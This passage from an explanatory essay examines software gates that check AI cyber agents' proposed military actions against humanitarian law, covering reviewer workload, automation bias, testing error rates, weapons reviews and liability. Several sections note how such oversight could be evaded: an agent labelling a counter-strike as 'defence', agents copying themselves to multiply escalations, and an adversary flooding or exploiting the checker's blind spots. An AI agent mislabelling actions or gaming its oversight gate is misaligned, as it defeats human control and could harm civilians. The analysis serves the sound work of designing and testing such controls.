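If staff treated the gate's *allow* as a finding of lawfulness, they might stop looking for such harm. A could reduce that risk by having the gate report "within orders" and by showing separately who assessed the law, when, and on which facts. In the generator case, the record would show that the legal assessment covered the blood software but not the diesel. An officer who noticed hospital deliveries on the schedule would then have a reason to reopen the assessment.

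### How many people escalation needs

The use of *escalate* may be the most important choice in the design, because it determines how much work is left for people. Suppose A's agents make 1,000 proposals an hour, the checker escalates 5% of them, and each takes six minutes to review (invented figures):

`1,000 × 0.05 × 6 minutes = 300 minutes of review per hour`

That is five hours of work every hour, so five reviewers would have no time for breaks or for cases that take longer. Keeping five people on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take at least 15 people.

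Five would still be too few in practice, because difficult cases arrive in bursts. If arrivals are random and review times vary, the queue for five reviewers has no stable length. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three and a half minutes with six reviewers and one minute with seven. If the escalation rate rises to 6%, ten more cases arrive each hour than five people can review. After eight hours, 80 cases are waiting, and a new one waits more than an hour and a half.

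The workload depends heavily on what counts as a proposal. At the same rates, the 1,000 or so targets of the Iran campaign's first day would have taken up only about 13 minutes of one reviewer's time each hour. A cyber agent might issue 1,000 commands while working on a single target, so a gate that escalates individual commands would need far more reviewers. Reviewers could instead approve a group of related steps, with limits that send the agent back to them if it finds something unexpected.

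AULA sets a maximum rate of escalation. If the agents exceed it, the gate narrows what they may do or requires a second approver. Blycha and colleagues apply the limit to a whole group of agents as well as to each one, because agents could otherwise multiply escalations by copying themselves. An agent cannot approve an escalation from a copy it made.

The limit protects reviewers from overload, but it has drawbacks. A second approver doubles the review work just when reviewers are falling behind. Narrowing the agents' authority means blocking some of their actions. If B learned how the limit worked, it could fill its servers with files that look partly medical, trigger hundreds of escalations and halt A's operation.

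### Approval by habit

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The risk grows as reviewers tire or lose interest. Blycha and colleagues cite a report on groups of AI agents that found decision fatigue can continue until review becomes reflexive. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Bloomberg report.

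The problem can still arise with an *escalate* verdict, even though it contains no recommendation to accept, because the reviewer knows that the agent proposed the action and that a commander probably wants it. Reviewers also get used to approving proposals because most of them are lawful. If one of the 50 proposals escalated each hour is unlawful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but misses every violation.

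AULA records each approval against a named person, which makes careless approvals traceable but, as Blycha and colleagues accept, does not prevent them. To help prevent them, A could require the reviewer to answer "How long can the hospital manage without this software?" and identify the evidence, instead of just pressing a button marked "approve". A could also secretly include proposals that ought to fail and count how many the reviewers reject.

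AULA's machine-learning component would learn from reviewers' past decisions, which makes it more important that they review carefully. It would be allowed to copy their refusals but not their approvals. If they consistently approved one kind of action, it could propose a new clause allowing that action, and once an officer agreed to the clause, such actions would no longer need review. This would save a lot of time if the earlier approvals were sound. But if tired reviewers had approved 200 requests without reading them, the new clause would turn those approvals into a standing permission.

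### When nobody answers in time

The checker also needs a rule for what happens while a question is waiting for a person's answer. If the default is *deny*, the action does not go ahead until a person approves it. If the default is *allow*, the action goes ahead unless a person vetoes it, so an unread message has the same effect as consent.

The revised US doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, may move towards the veto. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts these with current systems, in which a human initiates actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if the person monitoring has 80 cases waiting, most actions would happen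 before that person looked at them.

For an attack such as the wipe, *deny* is the better default, because IHL never obliges A to attack, though waiting may still endanger its soldiers. Some other actions are legally required, or protect people who may die while the checker waits. The First Geneva Convention, for example, requires the parties to search for the wounded without delay, particularly after a battle. A could therefore set a different default for each kind of action:

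| Proposed action | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the server | Deny | The law doesn't require the attack |
| Cancel an attack that has become unlawful | Allow at once | The law requires cancellation |
| Shoot down a missile heading for a town | Allow within limits set beforehand | Waiting may kill the people in the town |
| Extend an unarmed search for wounded soldiers | Allow over A's own territory | The duty to search applies without delay |

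The exceptions need narrow definitions. If "defensive" actions were always allowed, an agent might describe a counter-strike on C's computer as defence. The checker should choose the default based on what the action does and where, not on how the agent labels it. The beacon fires in Qin served a similar purpose, since a commander could not create the exception merely by declaring an emergency.

An approval can also be unsafe if the facts have changed since the request. Suppose the agent asks at 02:00 to delete the fuel schedule, and an officer approves at 02:40. AULA's gate would carry out exactly the act the officer approved, even if the hospital had started using the same files in the meantime or B's army had moved its schedule elsewhere. The gate should check the facts again just before the deletion and return the question to the officer if any fact that mattered to the approval has changed.

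## How would a checker be tested, and who answers for its mistakes?

Before A lets the gate control a real agent, its testers need to know how often the gate's verdicts are wrong. They would normally run the software on a set of cases and compare its verdicts with an answer key. This works well for spam filters, because people agree about nearly every email, but it is harder for attacks on shared servers. Courts have ruled on very few cyber operations under international law, and armed forces keep most of their own legal assessments secret, so the testers would have to write much of the key themselves.

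### Where test cases could come from

The Cyber Law Toolkit, the CCDCOE's online guide to state positions, also contains a few dozen invented scenarios with legal analysis. Two of them, one on operations against medical facilities and one on operations against data, together cover much of the server case. But the analysis often sets out competing views without choosing one, so testers would have to work out a separate answer for each state's settings. The correct answer for an operation that deletes civilian data without hurting anyone might be *allow* under Denmark's settings and *deny* under France's.

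A language model was probably trained on these scenarios and their analysis, so it could recall an answer instead of working it out. Testers would therefore need to change the facts. The scenarios also supply the facts, whereas a checker in use would depend on an agent to find them, and the agent might miss the blood software.

A's own files would give a more realistic mix. But some past approvals may have been wrong, and the files probably contain few clearly unlawful proposals, since officers tend to drop bad ideas before writing them up. A could also run the checker in the background for some months, with no power to stop anything, while its lawyers work as before. A panel would then examine every case in which the lawyers and the checker disagreed. This would test the checker on real proposals with incomplete evidence, but it would not reveal violations that both had missed.

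For rare and dangerous cases, testers would have to invent proposals and build a copy of a network for the agent to search. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, if money is available. Testers could use such a range to put a working blood-supply program and an army's fuel schedule on one machine and record whether the agent detected both. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, some of which may remain classified.

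### Scoring against lawyers who disagree

Suppose that most qualified lawyers would favour one answer in each hard case, and that a lawyer picked at random gives that answer 80% of the time (an invented figure). Two such lawyers would agree on only 68% of the cases:

`0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68`

A checker that always gave the majority's answer would score only 80% against an answer key written by one lawyer. To score 95%, it would have to give the same answer as that lawyer in many of the cases where the lawyer disagrees with the majority. The majority vote of a three-lawyer panel would match the wider majority in about 90% of cases, and that of a five-lawyer panel in about 94%. However, A's government may hold the minority view on a disputed rule, in which case its checker should disagree with the panel.

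Testers could instead sort the cases by how far the lawyers agree. The right verdict is *allow* or *deny* where nearly all of them agree, and *escalate* where they are split after applying A's own settings. Each group needs its own score, because a checker might recognise every obvious hospital and still return confident verdicts in cases that divide the lawyers. Officers and academics disagreed widely about incidental harm in earlier experiments, so many proportionality cases would belong in the *escalate* group. The test can show that the checker recognises those cases as hard, but not that it could decide them correctly.

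### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose A's agents make 10,000 proposals and 1% of them are unlawful. The checker catches 95% of the unlawful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the lawful ones. These rates are invented, and the example leaves out escalation.

| | Unlawful | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Allowed | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

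Only 95 of the 590 blocks (16%) are right. The checker is still useful, because it reduces the share of unlawful actions from one in 100 to about one in 1,900. But officers would find that most blocks were mistaken and might start to override them by habit.

Overall accuracy is misleading here. The checker gives the right verdict on 95% of proposals, while a program that allowed everything would be right on 99% but miss every violation. Testers should report missed violations and false alarms separately.

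They also need to state how common violations were in the test. If half the test cases are unlawful, 95% of this checker's blocks will be right, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. But only 16% of its blocks would be right in A's operations. If A then bought a better agent, so that only 0.1% of its proposals were unlawful, fewer than 2% of the same checker's blocks would be right. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% with the original agent would make nearly half the blocks right.

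### How many cases a test needs

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, expects that AI may one day determine which targets to hit. In the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), he says people must be confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A test can put an upper limit on how often the software fails, but it can't prove that the software will never fail. Establishing a smaller upper limit requires more test cases.

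If the checker misses a share p of unlawful proposals, its chance of getting through n independent unlawful cases without a miss is `(1 − p)ⁿ`. With a miss rate of 1%, it would get through 299 cases slightly less than 5% of the time:

`0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495`

So if testers try 299 unlawful cases and the checker catches them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. Even one miss raises the number they need:

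| Miss rate to support, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no miss | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The checker in the previous example, which misses 5%, would miss about 15 of the 299 and fail. The *WARBENCH* test of models as judges had 14 unlawful cases, so even a perfect score could have shown only that a model's miss rate was below about 19%.

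Collecting 299 unlawful cases is difficult. If 1% of real proposals are unlawful, lawyers would have to label about 30,000 to find that many. Lawyers could write the cases themselves, but then the test would measure only how well the checker handles violations that lawyers think of. The cases must also be independent. If the 299 are variations on 30 situations, and the checker treats all variations of a situation alike, a perfect score supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%. And if developers correct the software after a miss and rerun it on the same cases, the second result is weak evidence, because they have fitted the software to the test.

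The figure also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the checker misses hospital software that runs once a week, and such software makes up 1% of the test. If B wanted A to harm a hospital and take the blame, it could schedule the hospital software on all its shared servers to run once a week, and the checker would miss nearly every one. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives a physical example in which an adversary alters a school bus's appearance so that software classifies it as a military vehicle.

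Moving to a new theatre can have the same effect without any trickery. Hospitals in another country may use different software, in another language, and keep different backups. A would have to test again with local cases, or at least have more cases escalated at first.

For the same reason, somebody has to keep measuring the errors after deployment. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials on ten Pentagon AI projects about their work. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon division that helps teach staff the responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so the answers may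 improve.

### Does a checker need a weapons review?

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and can attach conditions. They approve a kind of tool in advance, while a checker judges one proposed use of it, so a checker that has passed its review can still return *allow* for an unlawful wipe.

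Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, so many parties to the Protocol probably do not comply. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Buchan argues that every state has a narrower duty anyway. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to ensure respect for IHL, and Buchan thinks they can do that only if they review new weapons before fielding them. This duty would cover only IHL and would begin later than the Article 36 duty, which starts as soon as a state studies the weapon.

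Whether a checker falls under these rules depends on what it does:

- **A gate that releases the action:** A weapon system includes software that is critical to carrying out an attack. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system, because one unbroken chain runs from spotting a missile to intercepting it. A gate whose *allow* immediately starts the wipe is arguably part of a similar chain, at least if the wipe counts as an attack.
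- **Software that advises a commander:** A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems that suggested people and buildings to target in Gaza, even though people made the final decisions. An advisory checker would probably qualify too.
- **Software that audits past operations:** This would probably not qualify, because it plays no part in choosing or attacking a target.

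A method of warfare is the general way a force uses its weapons. Letting agents attack whenever software returns *allow* could be a new method. If so, it would need a review even if A had already approved the agent and the checker separately.

According to Buchan, the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally. A 1979 Army regulation limited the definition of weapon systems to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A checker has no such effect, so A's lawyers could argue that it needs no review.

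In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Rain Liivoja, a law professor, recommend asking whether international law regulates what the software does, rather than arguing over such labels. Under this approach, a checker should have a legal review, because it exists to apply that law. That seems right, since a bad checker could cause more unlawful attacks than a bad missile.

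AI makes the review harder because developers often can't explain why a neural network gives a particular answer. A good test score may therefore be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". If technical experts can't satisfy the reviewers, Buchan expects strict conditions, such as defensive use only or constant human control. In one of Buchan's examples, an armed vehicle reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians at low speed in good weather but not at high speed in bad weather, so the reviewer gives commanders a checklist. The conditions for A's checker might limit it to networks that A's staff have mapped in the past week and to deletions that leave shared databases alone, and the gate could enforce both limits.

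Other states would have trouble judging whether the review was any good, because governments usually keep reviews secret. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states be open about how they review AI even when they cannot publish the results.

### What happens after an update

Buchan would require a new review after a material change to the system or a change in the state's legal obligations. For example, software that protects a state's own networks would need a new review if developers modified it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but making a drone lighter would not be enough to require one. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan considers more than Article 36 requires.

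A's updates might sort like this:

| Change to the checker | New review? |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording in the explanation of a *deny* | No |
| Routine additions to the list of hospitals | No, though A should check the data |
| A new language model fills in `serves(server, hospital)` | Probably |
| A's government decides that data is an object | Yes |

Even a small update can change which violations a checker catches. A supplier might describe a new model as a minor improvement, and its average score might stay the same even though it misses six violations that the old model caught and catches six that the old one missed. Testers should run both versions on the same cases and have a lawyer review every verdict that changed. If the new model is materially different, the earlier 299 successes no longer support the claim about its miss rate. The testers then need new cases, because the developers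 may have seen the old ones.

That is a heavy burden for software that changes every month. Goussac and Liivoja compare acquiring military AI to buying a service rather than a product, because developers keep modifying it, while legal reviews usually follow a fixed sequence of purchasing steps. The June memorandum would help A control when changes take effect. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A could then keep the old version until it had tested the new one, but it would wait longer for security fixes.

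Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. A memo Hegseth signed in September 2026 says legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also forbids repeat safety reviews of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. It does not cover cyber agents, but a similar limit would be hard to meet for a checker. If each lawyer on a panel needed half an hour per case (an invented figure), labelling 299 cases would take nearly 19 working days. The cases would have to be prepared before the ten days began.

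### The American directive and the Geneva talks

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A former official whose office rewrote the directive explains in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". The directive also doesn't regulate research and prototypes.

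Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year thereafter. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The update has several gaps to fill. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says "completely autonomous systems" may be needed and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 text also excludes cyber capabilities, so a stricter version might still not apply to the agent that wipes B's server.

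Congress could set a rule itself. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Applying such a rule to the server would raise the question of whether a wipe that delays transfusions is a use of lethal force.

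International talks have not produced a binding rule either. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm. When its parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they had a report from their expert group that already contained "elements for an instrument" on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol based on the report, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations.

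States instead approved a two-year mandate that does not commit them to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported.

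No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so for now A's reviewers must apply general IHL. The ICRC wants a future treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. If states agreed, a checker's test results could become evidence of whether the agent it checks is predictable enough to use. But the treaty talks concern lethal weapons, so the treaty might not cover an agent that deletes files.

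### The state, the commander and the supplier

In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The aftermath illustrates how responsibility can be divided. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million in a 1996 settlement, without admitting liability. The Navy court-martialled nobody. American courts dismissed a lawsuit that relatives had brought against the government and against companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system.

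A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so A is responsible for an unlawful wipe that its checker allows, whether the mistake came from a lawyer, a programmer or a model. Under Hague Convention IV of 1907, which the United States has joined, a state that violates the laws of land war is liable to pay compensation if the case demands it. But a mistaken attack isn't always unlawful. A would probably argue that its staff took every feasible precaution and could not have known about the hospital.

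A's own test results could undermine that argument. If A knew that the checker often missed software that runs once a week, investigators would ask why nobody looked for such software by other means. A known miss rate does not by itself make using the checker unlawful, since human lawyers miss violations too. To compare the two, A would have to measure its lawyers' miss rate, which few armed forces are likely to have done.

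Commanders must take precautions themselves, and they can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This rule is hard to apply to software because an agent cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to examine the commander's own decision to use the agent. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, which the United States has not joined, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the person who launched it knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. In the earlier example, nobody knew which five of the 10,000 proposals were the missed violations. A could therefore be responsible for five unlawful actions even though no individual is guilty of a war crime.

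Military discipline can cover some of that gap, because US military law punishes negligent failures of duty. After the Kunduz hospital attack, US forces disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

Suppliers have the least legal exposure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs. This protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The last condition gives suppliers some reason to disclose a checker's known weaknesses, but they have little reason to look for new ones.

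### Should the supplier make the software lawful?

Supporters of "lawful by design" want developers to build legal limits into military AI from the start, instead of leaving lawyers to inspect a finished product. One advantage is that a developer can easily add a record of which hospital depends on which server while designing the database, but might have to rebuild the product to add it later. Another is that the supplier knows its model better than any buyer. Article 36 also supports this approach because it applies from the study stage.

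Goussac and Liivoja agree that industry is crucial to testing, and that a company may hold performance data that reviewers need. They warn that contracts and trade secrets can prevent the company from sharing it, and that the duty to review remains with the state. An armed force that leaves the legal design to its supplier could lack the data and staff to tell whether the result is lawful.

Buchan likewise argues that a buyer cannot rely on the seller's opinion of a weapon's legality, or on another state's review. The seller may exaggerate, and the buyer may combine the weapon with equipment that the seller never considered. For example, a company might test a checker thoroughly with its own agent, and A might then connect it to a different agent that describes servers differently.

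A could get most of the benefits of lawful design through a contract that requires the supplier to share its test results and failures, let A run secret test cases, and notify A of every model change. A's own lawyers would still choose the legal settings.

The June memorandum complicates this division of work by directing agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on. The wording leaves unclear whether a company could keep that power with the government's approval. If not, a supplier's safety filter could warn the government about an unlawful use but not block it.

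### Overriding *deny* and relying on *allow*

Suppose the checker returns *deny* because it has found the blood software, and a commander orders the wipe anyway. A denial cannot make a lawful attack unlawful, and the commander may have good evidence that the hospital moved its software to another machine the day before. But a reasonable commander would take the denial into account. With the invented rates used earlier, it raises the chance that the proposal is unlawful from 1% to 16%, which is enough to justify reading the reasons. If patients died, a prosecutor trying to prove that the commander knew of the danger could start with the gate's log.

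Overriding the gate may also be an offence in itself. If A's orders let only a general override it, a colonel who overrides it has disobeyed those orders, even if the wipe was lawful under IHL.

An *allow* can help a commander show that a mistake was reasonable, provided A had tested the checker for this kind of operation and the commander had no reason to doubt it. It helps much less if the commander knew about something missing from the software's data, such as the motorway crash that filled the hospital.

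Responsibility also depends on whether the checker got the facts or the law wrong. If it wrongly reported that no hospital used the server, the commander lacked the knowledge that the war crime requires. If it reported the hospital correctly but applied the law wrongly, the commander knew the facts, and a mistaken belief that an attack is legal is generally no defence. State A can less easily excuse a mistake of law than a mistake of fact, because it approved the rules. If A's reading of a rule is wrong, every wipe that the checker allows because of that reading may be a violation by A.

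Commanders might also have to justify not using the checker. Which precautions are feasible depends on the means available, so once A has a tested checker that answers in seconds, a lawyer could argue that running it is as basic as consulting a no-strike list. The argument would be weaker if the link was down, or if A had tested the checker only on another country's networks.
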